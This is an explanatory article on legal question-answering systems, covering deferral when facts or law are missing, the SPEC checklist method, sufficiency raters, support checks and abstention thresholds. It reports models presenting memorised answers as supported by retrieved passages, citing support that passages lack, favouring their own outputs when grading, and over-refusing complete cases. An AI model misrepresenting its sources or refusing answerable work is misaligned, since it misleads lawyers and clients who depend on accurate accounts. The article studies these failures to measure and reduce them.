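With the plain prompt, the four systems deferred correctly in about 15% of incomplete cases on average. They did worst when a case was nearly complete. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM caught only 7% of cases missing one fact, while GPT 5.2 caught 70% of cases missing four. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Such an error might deny benefits to a worker who was owed them.

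The plain prompt asked for a clear determination and did not offer "inconclusive" as an answer, so the 15% figure measures what the models do when nobody asks for a flag, not what they can do. Many people use these systems without asking for one.

Explicit instructions helped every model they were tried on, but they made GPT 5.2 too cautious. Its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.90 on incomplete cases and fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on complete ones, or roughly 83 more correct deferrals and 19 fewer correct decisions. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much a needless delay harms a claimant compared with a premature denial. Afane and colleagues describe a general trade-off between deferring and deciding, but in this comparison only GPT 5.2 shows it strongly. On complete cases, Gemini 3's accuracy fell by two points and Sonnet 4.5's rose by six.

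The researchers also combined the explicit instructions with each of five established prompting techniques on GPT 5.2. Chain-of-thought, for example, has the model reason step by step before it answers, and multi-agent debate has several copies of the model argue with one another. All five scored lower overall than the explicit instructions alone, at 0.61 to 0.71 against 0.80. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on complete cases from 0.68 to 0.87 but lowered it on incomplete ones from 0.90 to 0.57, possibly because a model reasoning towards a decision tends to reach one. When the researchers used the same techniques but told the model to look for gaps, accuracy rose to between 0.84 and 0.96 on incomplete cases and dropped to between 0.50 and 0.74 on complete ones.

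### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes the system list what a decision requires before it can decide. A retrieval step first collects every relevant passage from the guidance and keeps multi-part rules whole. A planning step then writes instructions suited to the question. The system then runs three "agents", which are separate calls to a language model, each with a different task.

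1. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, further considerations and principles from case law. It does not look at whether the claimant meets them.
2. The second agent compares each item with the facts. It marks an item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting words, or marks it "unaddressed". It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical to the outcome or irrelevant to this case.
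3. The third agent reviews that work as a supervisor would. It can overturn a "satisfied" mark that is legally too weak, and it can decide that a supposed gap follows reasonably from the stated facts or would not change the outcome.

If no critical gap remains, the system issues a determination. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive" and lists the facts it needs. In the paper's notation, $R$ is the set of requirements, $F$ the set of facts in the question, and the gap is

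$$G = \{\, r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by } F \,\}.$$

The system should decide only when $G$ is empty.

One of the paper's cases shows where judgement is needed. An employer cut a worker's pay from \$35 to \$25 an hour and said budget constraints made the cut permanent. The worker quit within a week. The usual local rate for the job was \$32 to \$38. The guidance requires that the reduction was unreasonable and that the worker objected and did not accept the new terms. The adjudicator also considers the employer's finances and whether the cut affected everyone in the same class of work.

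The first agent would list these points. The second could mark the pay figures as satisfied, but the question does not mention an objection or anyone else's pay. The third would have to decide whether quitting within a week is enough to show an objection, and whether the treatment of colleagues could change the result. If that treatment could matter, the useful output is a question for the employer: "Did you cut other workers' pay as well?"

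The rules for the second agent address common mistakes. A finding that misconduct was severe requires facts about frequency, extent and intent, and a comparison requires actual numbers. The agent must not treat an unmentioned fact as absent, and conflicting accounts from worker and employer count as a critical gap. To prevent excessive caution, another rule has the system accept uncontradicted statements without asking for proof.

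SPEC ran on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with that model's own results. On incomplete cases, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.08 with the plain prompt, 0.44 with explicit instructions and 0.89 inside SPEC. Its accuracy on complete cases was nearly the same with explicit instructions (0.90) as inside SPEC (0.89).

The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Complete | Incomplete |
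|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fixed prompts instead of tailored ones | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| One agent does all three jobs | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| First and second agents merged | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Second and third agents merged | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisor contributes most. The evidence for ranking the parts is weak, because the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 is about seven cases out of 139. The table better supports the value of a single call that lists the requirements, checks them and reviews its own work. That call scored 0.75 on incomplete cases, well above the 0.44 that Sonnet 4.5 scored with explicit instructions. A team that cannot run several calls per question can probably still get much of the benefit with one. Using other models inside SPEC shifted the balance towards deciding with Gemini 3 and towards deferring with GPT 5.2.

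The researchers created the gaps in this test by removing facts from complete cases, whereas real files contain vague statements and facts whose relevance is disputed. They also wrote the rules for finding gaps, so the rules may fit these cases better than others. All the questions concern one state's unemployment law.

Afane and colleagues cite research in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of real claims, and argue that SPEC's advantage would therefore probably be larger in practice. That is true against most of the alternatives, but not against the cautious ones. If 87% of cases were incomplete, GPT 5.2 with explicit instructions would score about 0.87 overall and SPEC 0.89. Tree-of-thoughts prompting, which explores several lines of reasoning, would score 0.90 when combined with gap instructions, despite getting only 53% of complete cases right. A program that declared every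 claim inconclusive would score 0.87, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when so many cases are incomplete.

For legal research, the larger limitation is that SPEC looks for missing facts but assumes that the retrieved law is complete. The checklist $R$ comes from the retrieved passages, so if the search misses a provision, its requirements never enter $R$. $G$ can then be empty, and the system will decide with confidence. A checklist can expose missing law when a passage refers to it, as the Korean fire decree refers to another decree for "floor area". It would not reveal the missing exception in the German motorist's case, because the general rule on blood samples does not mention that later exception.

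### Permission to leave out a citation

Instructions can also change how an answer looks without changing much of its substance. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination, without retrieved text. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but not citations, yet the models cited statutes in most answers. For the 118 civil-law questions, Liao then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it could reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the exact number. Each model answered every question five times under each prompt.

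| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Answers citing an article, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7% | 72.4% | 96.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 4.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 42.5% | 42.5% | 79.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 5.3% |

Three models almost stopped citing articles, and their accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Most of their earlier citations had not named the article that governed the question. Under the original prompt, the three models cited the governing article in 8% to 11% of their civil-law answers. On one question, Gemma chose the correct option all five times and cited 15 articles across those answers, none of which governed the question.

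Continued citing was more justified for Qwen, which had named the governing article in about 53% of its answers. When Liao prompted the models to identify the applicable articles directly, Qwen found the right one for 42.4% of questions, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. This pattern suggests that permission removes more citations from models with less knowledge of statute law. Liao does not report how many of the remaining citations were correct, so permission may have removed some correct ones too.

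In the three models that had stopped naming articles, 85.7% of answers still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". A lawyer can look up Article 1146 and find that it doesn't apply, but can't check a reference to "the relevant provisions" in the same way. Fewer false article numbers is still an improvement, since false citations end up in court filings. But a developer who counts citations would think the model had become much more careful, even though its answers are no better supported. In a RAG system, the instruction should therefore ask for the passage that supports each legal claim, and the program should treat a claim without one as unsupported.

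### A sample instruction

The prompt below combines these findings with the labels proposed earlier for lawyers. It is untested, so a team should measure missed and false flags on its own questions before using it.

```
Answer the question from the numbered passages.

1. List everything the answer depends on: rules, definitions,
   exceptions, the version in force, the place, and facts about
   the client.
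2. Beside each item, copy the words that settle it, from a passage
   or from the question. If nothing settles it, write "absent".
3. Set "status" to one of these:
   sufficient         every part of the question has support, or the
                      passages correct a mistaken assumption in it
   partly_answerable  at least one part has support, and the client
                      can safely act on that part alone
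   missing_facts      the answer changes with a fact not given
   missing_law        a rule, definition, exception or version
                      is absent
   If law and facts are both missing, use missing_facts and list both.
4. In "answer", cover only the supported parts. Leave it empty for
   missing_facts and missing_law.
5. In "missing", write a question to the client for each absent fact
   and name each absent source.
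6. Do not state a rule, number or exception from memory. If you recall
   law that could change the answer, name it in "check".
7. If the passages settle every item, answer the question. Do not
   decline only because other law might exist.
```

Suppose the tenant asks when the landlord must return the deposit and whether the landlord owes interest on it. The search finds the deadline but nothing on interest. The output should look like this:

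```
{
  "items": [
    {"item": "deadline for returning the deposit",
     "source": "passage 3",
     "words": "within 21 days after the tenancy ends"},
    {"item": "interest on the deposit",
     "source": "absent",
     "words": ""}
  ],
  "status": "partly_answerable",
  "answer": "The landlord has 21 days after the tenancy ends to return
             the deposit (passage 3). The sources found do not cover
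             interest.",
  "missing": ["the provision on interest, if there is one"],
  "check": []
}
```

The program reads "status" and treats every value except "sufficient" as a refusal flag for at least part of the question. If the status is "missing_law" and the answer field contains text, the program deletes the text. Even if the status is "sufficient", it flags the reply when an item is absent. It also searches the named passage for each quotation, which would catch a reply that cites support the passage does not contain, as the DeepSeek model did with its common factors. If a reply doesn't fit the schema, the program retries once and then refers the case to a person. These checks are ordinary string comparisons and take almost no compute. They can't determine whether a genuine quotation settles the item, which requires a reader or a separate checking model.

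The prompt puts the list of items before the status because a language model writes from left to right, so a status written first cannot draw on a list written later. Setiawan also tried asking the models to reason about sufficiency before deciding, which helped little. However, the paper's description of the output format puts the decision before the reasoning. If the software enforced that order, the models decided before they had written any reasoning. Putting the flag first does let the program stop the reply as soon as the flag appears. Models that reason privately before producing visible output may be able to put the flag first and still base it on reasoning.

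The content of the model's reasoning seems to matter more than the order. Chain-of-thought alone made GPT 5.2 defer less often in the Colorado study, while a list of requirements made Sonnet 4.5 defer more often. The prompt therefore asks the model to list what the answer depends on rather than just think step by step.

Rule 6 keeps memorised knowledge out of the answer but lets the model use it to raise a doubt in the "check" field. Banning that knowledge altogether would be hard to enforce and probably unwise. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases in German public law without retrieval. Models that were better at reciting statutes from memory tended to write better opinions (correlation 0.92). Retrieved statutes added at most 4.1 points on a 100-point scale for the seven models tested with them, and supplying the statutes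 cited in the reference solutions added two to six. The correlation does not prove that memory causes good opinions, since stronger models may be better at both reciting and writing, but it does suggest that a model needs to know some law to spot which issues a case raises.

Partial answers need a strict rule because a supported detail can make an unsupported conclusion look sound. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labels an answer "partially supported" only if the context supports its main conclusion but does not support another important claim. If the main conclusion lacks support, the label is "unsupported", no matter how many other details are accurate. The sample prompt applies the same idea to the parts of a question.

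Rule 7 is there because GPT 5.2 declined too many complete cases when given explicit instructions. Setiawan found a similar problem with small models. When all the passages were good, an explicit rule about abstaining lowered the share of questions they answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. About 54% of the lost answers had been wrong, and the rest correct. A team that finds too many false flags could also add a worked example of a complete answer, alongside one of a proper refusal.

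The format leaves out a confidence score. In a pilot by Demir, GPT-6 Luna's confidence scores averaged 0.91 when it picked the wrong holding, so including them would lead readers to trust wrong answers.

No wording of this prompt will reliably catch a passage that is clear, relevant and wrong. Setiawan tested this by replacing the correct name, date or number in a passage with a plausible false one. The small models still answered 41.6% of these questions when told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and 63% of those answers repeated the false detail. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. In a sense, they were following the instruction, because the passage did contain enough information for an answer. Larger models may do better, but Setiawan did not test them. The legal equivalent is the repealed statute with its 14-day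 deadline. The "version in force" item gives the model a chance to catch this error, but only if the passage includes its dates.

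## Using a separate check before the answer

The sample prompt has one model both judge the passages and write the answer. A system can instead use separate software to decide whether the passages are enough to answer the question, or whether a draft answer stays within them. The system then acts on that decision, regardless of what the answering model would have written.

One reason to use a separate check is that many models ignore the instruction to decline. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told twelve open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40% to 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient context, and declined up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient context. Another reason is that a model may favour its own draft when grading it. *When the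 Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites research in which models recognised and favoured their own outputs.

Retrieval can also make a model abstain less often. In an experiment by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text, GPT-4o on 34.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100%. With retrieved text, the rates fell to 52%, 31.2% and 18.6% respectively. Some of that fall is desirable, because the retrieved text often supplies the answer. The figures seem to come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and about 77% of its contexts were sufficient. Clearer evidence comes from 52 questions whose context people had labelled insufficient. Gemini answered 40.4% of them incorrectly, Claude 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%.

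The table lists three checks from cheapest to most expensive, using the tenant's question about the deposit deadline.

| Check | Extra cost | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity cut-off | Almost none | A collection with nothing on tenancy | A passage on deposits without the deadline |
| Sufficiency rater | One model call before the answer | The missing deadline | An exception that the passages never mention |
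| Support check | A full draft, then a test of each claim | "30 days" added from memory | An exception that the draft leaves out |

None of the three catches a repealed deadline unless the passage carries its dates.

### A cut-off on similarity

Vector search already scores each passage for its similarity to the question, so the program only has to compare the best score with a fixed cut-off. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that does this for US federal and state tax guidance. If the best passage scores below the cut-off, the system tells the analyst that the evidence is insufficient. Human reviewers rated it 88% accurate at declining when the documents held no answer, though the whole test had only 55 questions.

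*Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agent for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering in Judicial Forensics* (Xi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of signal differently. Its system for Chinese law stores questions with standard answers and the legal basis for each. If a stored entry scores above 0.6, a model writes two to four sentences from it and cites the provisions. If none does, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-v3.1 each answer without a stored entry. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scores the three answers for correctness, legality, completeness, clarity and faithfulness, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

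This design relies on the models' memorised knowledge when the search finds no close match. The fourth model has no retrieved law to check the three answers against, and the system selects one even if all three are wrong. People review good answers before the system adds them to its collection, but this does more to keep errors out of the collection than to protect the person who asked.

With GPT-4o as the main model, the average grade rose from 0.883 without retrieval to 0.891 with it, and to 0.914 with the three-model fallback. The same Gemini model picked the answers and graded them, which probably inflates the fallback's grade. Every test question also had a reference answer, so the test gave no credit for declining. The developers could make the system decline just by replacing the fallback with a message that it found no supporting source.

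Choosing the cut-off is harder. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, set it at 0.65 for questions about financial regulation, nearly all of it Mexican. At least one passage met the cut-off for 135 of 191 questions, but for 35 of those 135 the passages lacked some or all of the facts needed. Several of these 35 questions were about a benchmark interest rate, and the search returned official notices for the wrong date. In an earlier test, a change to the search raised the number of questions with a passage that met the cut-off from 25 to 44 out of 50, but only one more question got a passage that contained the answer. AI agents labelled whether the passages contained the needed facts, and no regulatory expert has checked the labels.

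The problem is general. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested 11 search methods on 28 datasets. They measured how well the top passage's score separates successful searches from failed ones, using AUROC, the chance that a successful search has a higher score than a failed one (0.5 is no better than a coin toss). The score had an AUROC of up to 0.754 on ordinary subject matching, but only 0.520 to 0.611 on questions that need reasoning. Because the score mostly reflects subject matter, a passage about deductions from a deposit will score well for a question about the deposit deadline, whether or not it states the deadline.

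Holdcroft and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of the first and 25th passages is a better signal and also takes no extra computation. Accuracy was 63.5% when the system answered every reasoning question, 65.8% when it answered only the 10% with the highest top scores, and 74.1% when it answered only the 10% with the largest gaps. The gap may work less well for law. If a collection holds 25 or more near-identical provisions, such as the same clause in many contracts, they would all get high scores and the gap would be small, even when the right one was among them. The study also counted a search as successful if it found a single relevant document, which is a weaker condition than sufficient context.

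A low cut-off is still useful for questions far outside the collection, such as a divorce question put to a tax database, but it should not be the only check.

### A rater that reads the question and the passages

A sufficiency rater is a model that reads the question and the passages and labels whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, without writing the answer. Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer each one, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt also includes the date of the question and one worked example.

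They tested this rater on 115 general-knowledge questions that people had labelled. The passages often named the right person or place without containing the answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | 87.0% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | Yes |
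| Search for the correct answer's wording | 80.9% | Yes |

At 93% accuracy, the rater made about eight errors, split evenly between missed and false flags. With so few questions, its true accuracy on this kind of material could plausibly be from 87% to 96%.

FLAMe is cheaper, but it can process only about 1,600 tokens (roughly 1,200 words) at a time. Joren and colleagues therefore split the context into pieces, had FLAMe judge each one separately, and called the context sufficient if any one piece was. This rule works poorly for law. The Korean question about the windowless floor needs a test from one decree and a definition from another. If the two fall in different pieces, FLAMe would judge each piece insufficient and wrongly flag the whole context as insufficient.

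The same prompt did worse in a later test. Chen and colleagues ran it on GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, with six datasets that pair each sufficient item with a similar insufficient one. In some pairs, the insufficient item lacks a needed passage, and in others, its question is changed to one that the passages do not answer. The rater scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5. For a yes-or-no rater, this score is in effect the average of its accuracy on sufficient and on insufficient items, so it is roughly comparable with the 93%. The drop probably reflects a harder test, since the model is newer.

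GPT-6 Luna's lowest score, 0.676, was on the dataset of invented news stories, where a needed passage was deleted and other coverage of the same events was left in. Of the six datasets, this is the closest to a legal search that returns the right statute without the right section. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.540 overall with the same prompt, so a team cannot save money by giving the prompt to a very small model.

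Chen and colleagues also built a small rater, RINSE, which adds up three signals. The first measures whether the passages cover each part of the question, and the second whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer. The third comes from the internal state of a small language model that has processed the top passages together. RINSE was the best rater in the comparison, scoring 0.837 and taking 36.5 milliseconds per question. When it was used to decide whether to call the twelve answering models, the share of insufficient questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% on average, and the share of sufficient questions fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. The benefit was modest, with about 38 fewer missed flags and 23 more false flags out of 300 questions of each kind.

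Raters can also be very cautious. The trained rater in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient contexts, but it rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. None of these tests used legal text, so a legal team would need to measure both rates on its own questions.

### When the model is right anyway

Joren and colleagues rejected the rule that a system should decline whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, because it would discard many correct answers. They tested models on 452 questions from FreshQA and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, two sets whose questions often require facts from several passages. When the rater found the context insufficient, the three largest models still answered correctly about 35% to 62% of the time.

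Joren and colleagues give several reasons why a model can answer correctly when the context is insufficient. Some questions have so few possible answers that the model can guess, such as whether there is a solar eclipse this year or which of two bands has more members. For others, the passages supply some of the facts needed, and the model infers the rest or recalls it from memory. One context lists the actresses in a film but not the television role that the question asks about. A model may also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or work through a long cross-reference between lists. Sometimes the rater or the grader is wrong. But Joren and colleagues think the main reason is that the models had learned many of the answers in training.

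The range may overstate how often models answer correctly without sufficient context. On questions whose context people had labelled insufficient, the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. Those questions were deliberately difficult, which could explain the difference, but the rater could also have caused it by wrongly marking some contexts as insufficient.

To keep some of the correct answers, the researchers combined the rater's label $s$ (1 or 0) with the model's own confidence $c$. For Gemini and GPT-4o, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, then estimates the chance that the answer is right:

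$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}$$

The system answers if $p$ is above a chosen threshold. Suppose the fitted weights are $b_0=-2$, $b_1=3$ and $b_2=1$, and the threshold is 0.7. If the model is 80% confident that the landlord has 21 days, $p$ is 0.80 with the deadline passage and 0.60 without it, so the system answers only when it has the passage. If the model is 97% confident, $p$ is 0.71 even without the passage, so the system answers although nothing in the context supports its answer.

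Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually raises selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Adding the rater's label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same questions when it answered about 70% of them. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the fitted weight for the label was zero and selective accuracy did not improve.

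These experiments used models from 2024 and no legal data. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with a different score. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 cut coverage from 84% to 74.3% and the share of wrong answers from 27.1% to 21%. This supports using a threshold but does not show whether the rater's label would still add 2–10% with current models.

The label may matter more in regulation than it did in those tests. Hu and colleagues gave eleven models 98 questions with complete evidence, and every model answered at least 95 correctly. When models are that reliable with sufficient context, there are few wrong answers for a confidence score to identify. But these were short factual questions with at most three passages each, so the results could differ for longer legal arguments.

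### Whether to keep a correct but unsupported answer

The logistic regression counts a correct answer from memory as a success. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) do the same in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They define evidence as sufficient to the extent that a particular model answers correctly when given it, even if the model also draws on memory. They trained models to predict that success rate before answering medical diagnosis and general questions. This reduced the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, by up to 60%. If a system can predict that its answer from memory will be correct, declining to answer seems wasteful.

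The objection is stronger for better models. Hu and colleagues report that when the search returned nothing for 56 of the regulatory questions, Claude Fable 5 still answered 50 of them correctly, compared with 19 for the weakest model.

A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the doctor has read, but a lawyer needs an authority that the other side and the judge can check. A lawyer who knows that 50 of 56 answers are right still can't tell which six are wrong. Unsupported answers can also look supported. On the 35 questions with incomplete evidence, Hu and colleagues classified 314 responses from nine models instructed to answer every time. In 38% of the responses, the answer was presented as supported by the passages but did not appear in them. Another 29% were correct answers from memory, 25% were wrong answers from memory, and only 9% were refusals. Answers from memory were right only slightly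 more than half the time. A machine assigned these labels too, so the percentages are rough.

A system can still use the unsupported answer to guide another search, as the "check" field in the sample prompt does. Ten of the models got only 16 to 36 of the 98 questions with complete evidence right without the passages, so looking up the law is usually worth the delay. The flag should stay unless the second search finds the provision that supports the answer, however confident the model is.

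### Confidence rises with irrelevant text

Confidence is also a poor guide to support because almost any added text can raise it. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven measures of uncertainty on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. Some use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, and others compare ten sampled answers. One of the latter roughly counts the different meanings among the ten. For Mistral on PopQA, a set of factual questions, it fell from 4.18 without a passage to 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant one.

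The paper sets out five conditions that a good measure should meet when the system adds a passage:

1. If the answer stays the same and the passage supports it, uncertainty falls.
2. If the answer stays the same and the passage contradicts it, uncertainty rises.
3. If a contradicted answer gives way to a supported one, uncertainty falls.
4. If a supported answer gives way to a contradicted one, uncertainty rises.
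5. If the answer stays the same and the passage is irrelevant, uncertainty hardly changes.

No uncertainty measure met all five conditions. The measures mostly met the first and third, which require uncertainty to fall, and mostly failed the others. A measure that fell whenever text was added would produce this pattern.

Soudani and colleagues then corrected the measures with MiniCheck, a model that scores from 0 to 1 how well a passage supports a sentence. They multiplied the uncertainty by $1.20-\alpha$, where

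$$\alpha = 0.05E + 0.05R_1 + 0.90R_2.$$

Here $E$ is how closely the answers with and without the passage agree, $R_1$ is the passage's support for the answer given without it, and $R_2$ is its support for the answer given with it. If both answers are "21 days" and the passage fully supports them, $\alpha$ is 1 and the uncertainty shrinks to a fifth. If it gives them no support, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%. On PopQA, scaling the uncertainty this way raised one common measure's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.64 to 0.72. Nearly all the weight is on $R_2$, so most of the improvement comes from checking support. The conditions also assume that the passage is true, which fails for a repealed statute.

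Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, report a partly different result with other models of about 7 billion parameters. On one English test, a confidence score based on agreement between sampled answers had a Brier score of 0.127 without passages and 0.026 when one of ten passages contained the answer. With ten irrelevant passages, the Brier score worsened to 0.192, so confidence was least reliable when a system would need it to raise a flag. The models also refused many questions they could have answered without retrieval. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may do better.

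### Checking the draft against the passages

A support check splits the drafted answer into claims and tests whether the passages support each one. It would catch the tenant's "30 days" if the passages contained no such figure. It takes the most computation because the system has to write the whole answer first and discards it if the check fails.

Checking that citations exist does not ensure that they support the claims. Shanivendra's program tests whether every paragraph has a citation in the required format, triggers a new draft if one is missing, and declines to answer after repeated failures. All accepted answers met the format, but human reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the claim in 94.5% of cases.

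Support checks do well on clear claims. The one in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) correctly judged 95.2% of claims in the Wikipedia-based FEVER dataset and 87.3% in a set of scientific claims. It is instructed to treat ambiguous cases as supported, which is the wrong default for a legal system. It also uses a similarity cut-off to select evidence, and its accuracy on FEVER dropped sharply when the cut-off went above 0.5, presumably because the higher cut-off excluded useful evidence.

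Recognising missing evidence is harder. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in a fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with too little or conflicting evidence. On the invented news stories, Chen and colleagues found that four methods that read a drafted answer barely distinguished sufficient from insufficient context, with scores of 0.503 to 0.520. Those methods used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but the result is still a reason not to check drafts with the cheapest model available.

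Even a perfect support check would pass the answer that the German motorist's blood sample was unlawful. The general rule supports every claim in that answer, and the check tests only the claims in the draft, so it misses the exception that the draft leaves out. The check also cannot catch a false refusal flag, because a model that declines to answer produces no draft to check.

Some of this checking can happen before the draft. The system in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) first has a model copy out the exact sentences that support an answer, then writes the answer from them in a second step. If the first step finds no such sentences, the program can decline without generating a draft. The system gives the model the whole document instead of only the passage that matched, so the input includes any exception elsewhere in that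 document. Finding an exception in another statute would still require a separate search.

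## Choosing which answers to withhold

The checks described so far give the program a label or a score for each question. Someone still has to decide how doubtful an answer may be before the program withholds it. Withholding more answers keeps more wrong ones from reaching the client, but it also sends lawyers more questions the program could have answered.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and cost

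Suppose a system drafts answers to 100 tenancy questions and gives each draft a probability $p$ of being right. $p$ is 0.95 for 40 drafts, 0.85 for 20, 0.70 for another 20, and 0.40 for the last 20. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so the four groups contain 38, 17, 14 and 8 correct drafts, or 77 in total.

If the system gives all 100 answers, its coverage is 100% and its selective accuracy is 77%. If it withholds the 20 drafts at 0.40, coverage falls to 80%. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 69 are right, so selective accuracy rises to 86%. But eight of the withheld drafts were right, and a person now reviews them needlessly.

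Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless review. Call this ratio $k$. Giving the answer costs $k$ if the draft is wrong, or $k(1-p)$ on average. Withholding it costs 1 if the draft was right, or $p$ on average. The system should therefore answer only when

$$k(1-p) < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

The cut-off is 0.50 for $k=1$, 0.83 for $k=5$ and 0.91 for $k=10$. The table shows the results of applying these cut-offs to the 100 questions, with loss measured in needless reviews.

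| Answer if $p$ exceeds | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong answers | Needless reviews | Cost, $k=1$ | Cost, $k=5$ | Cost, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 100% | 77% | 23 | 0 | 23 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 86% | 11 | 8 | **19** | 63 | 118 |
| 0.83 | 60% | 92% | 5 | 22 | 27 | **47** | 72 |
| 0.91 | 40% | 95% | 2 | 39 | 41 | 49 | **59** |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues is another form of it, since their penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points per mistake equals $k$. A threshold $t$ of 0.75 corresponds to $k=3$, and 0.9 to $k=9$.

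The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that drafts marked 0.85 are right 85% of the time. It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally harmful and that the reviewer always finds the right answer. A wrong limitation period is worse than a wrong page number because it can end a claim, so a firm may want a higher $k$ for questions about deadlines.

Only needless reviews count as a cost here. A firm that pays for every review might prefer to count them all. Withholding would then always cost 1, and the cut-off would be $1-1/k$, which is 0.80 for $k=5$ and 0.90 for $k=10$. The choice therefore hardly changes the cut-off once wrong answers are expensive.

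More importantly, $p$ for a refusal flag should be the chance that the draft is both right and supported by the passages. The logistic regression on rater labels does not estimate this. The simplest remedy is to run the sufficiency check first and apply the cost rule only to the drafts that pass.

Raising the confidence cut-off can make the answers a model keeps more accurate, but it can also leave far fewer of them. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) raised the cut-off for one model from 0.7 to 0.95. When the model checked answers to multilingual exam questions, its accuracy rose from 94.90% to 99.18%, but only 28% of its judgments passed the higher cut-off. When it rated the quality of responses, accuracy rose from 46.89% to 69.27%, but only 1.72% of its ratings passed, and about 31% of those were still wrong.

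### Getting a probability the rule can use

The model in that test, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each listed option instead of generating text. The company TypeSafe released it in September 2026 as the first "System One" model, after Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Jev reads a text, a question and a list of options, and answers in about 0.2 seconds, according to *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). By October, a community index listed more than 170 decision models, according to Demir.

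These models also return a field called "confidence", which is easy to mistake for $p$. With $K$ options, Jev computes it from the probability of the top option as

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

according to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026). Four open decision models use a different formula, which *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) identified as one minus the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the options. On a yes-or-no question where the top option has a probability of 0.83, the field would read 0.66 under Jev's formula and 0.34 under the other. A developer who applied the cut-off for $k=5$ to either field would withhold far too many answers. The cut-off belongs on the option's probability.

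Other scores aren't probabilities. The confidence score in *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (2026) combines six retrieval signals with fixed weights, so a reader can't tell from a score of 0.83 how often such answers are right.

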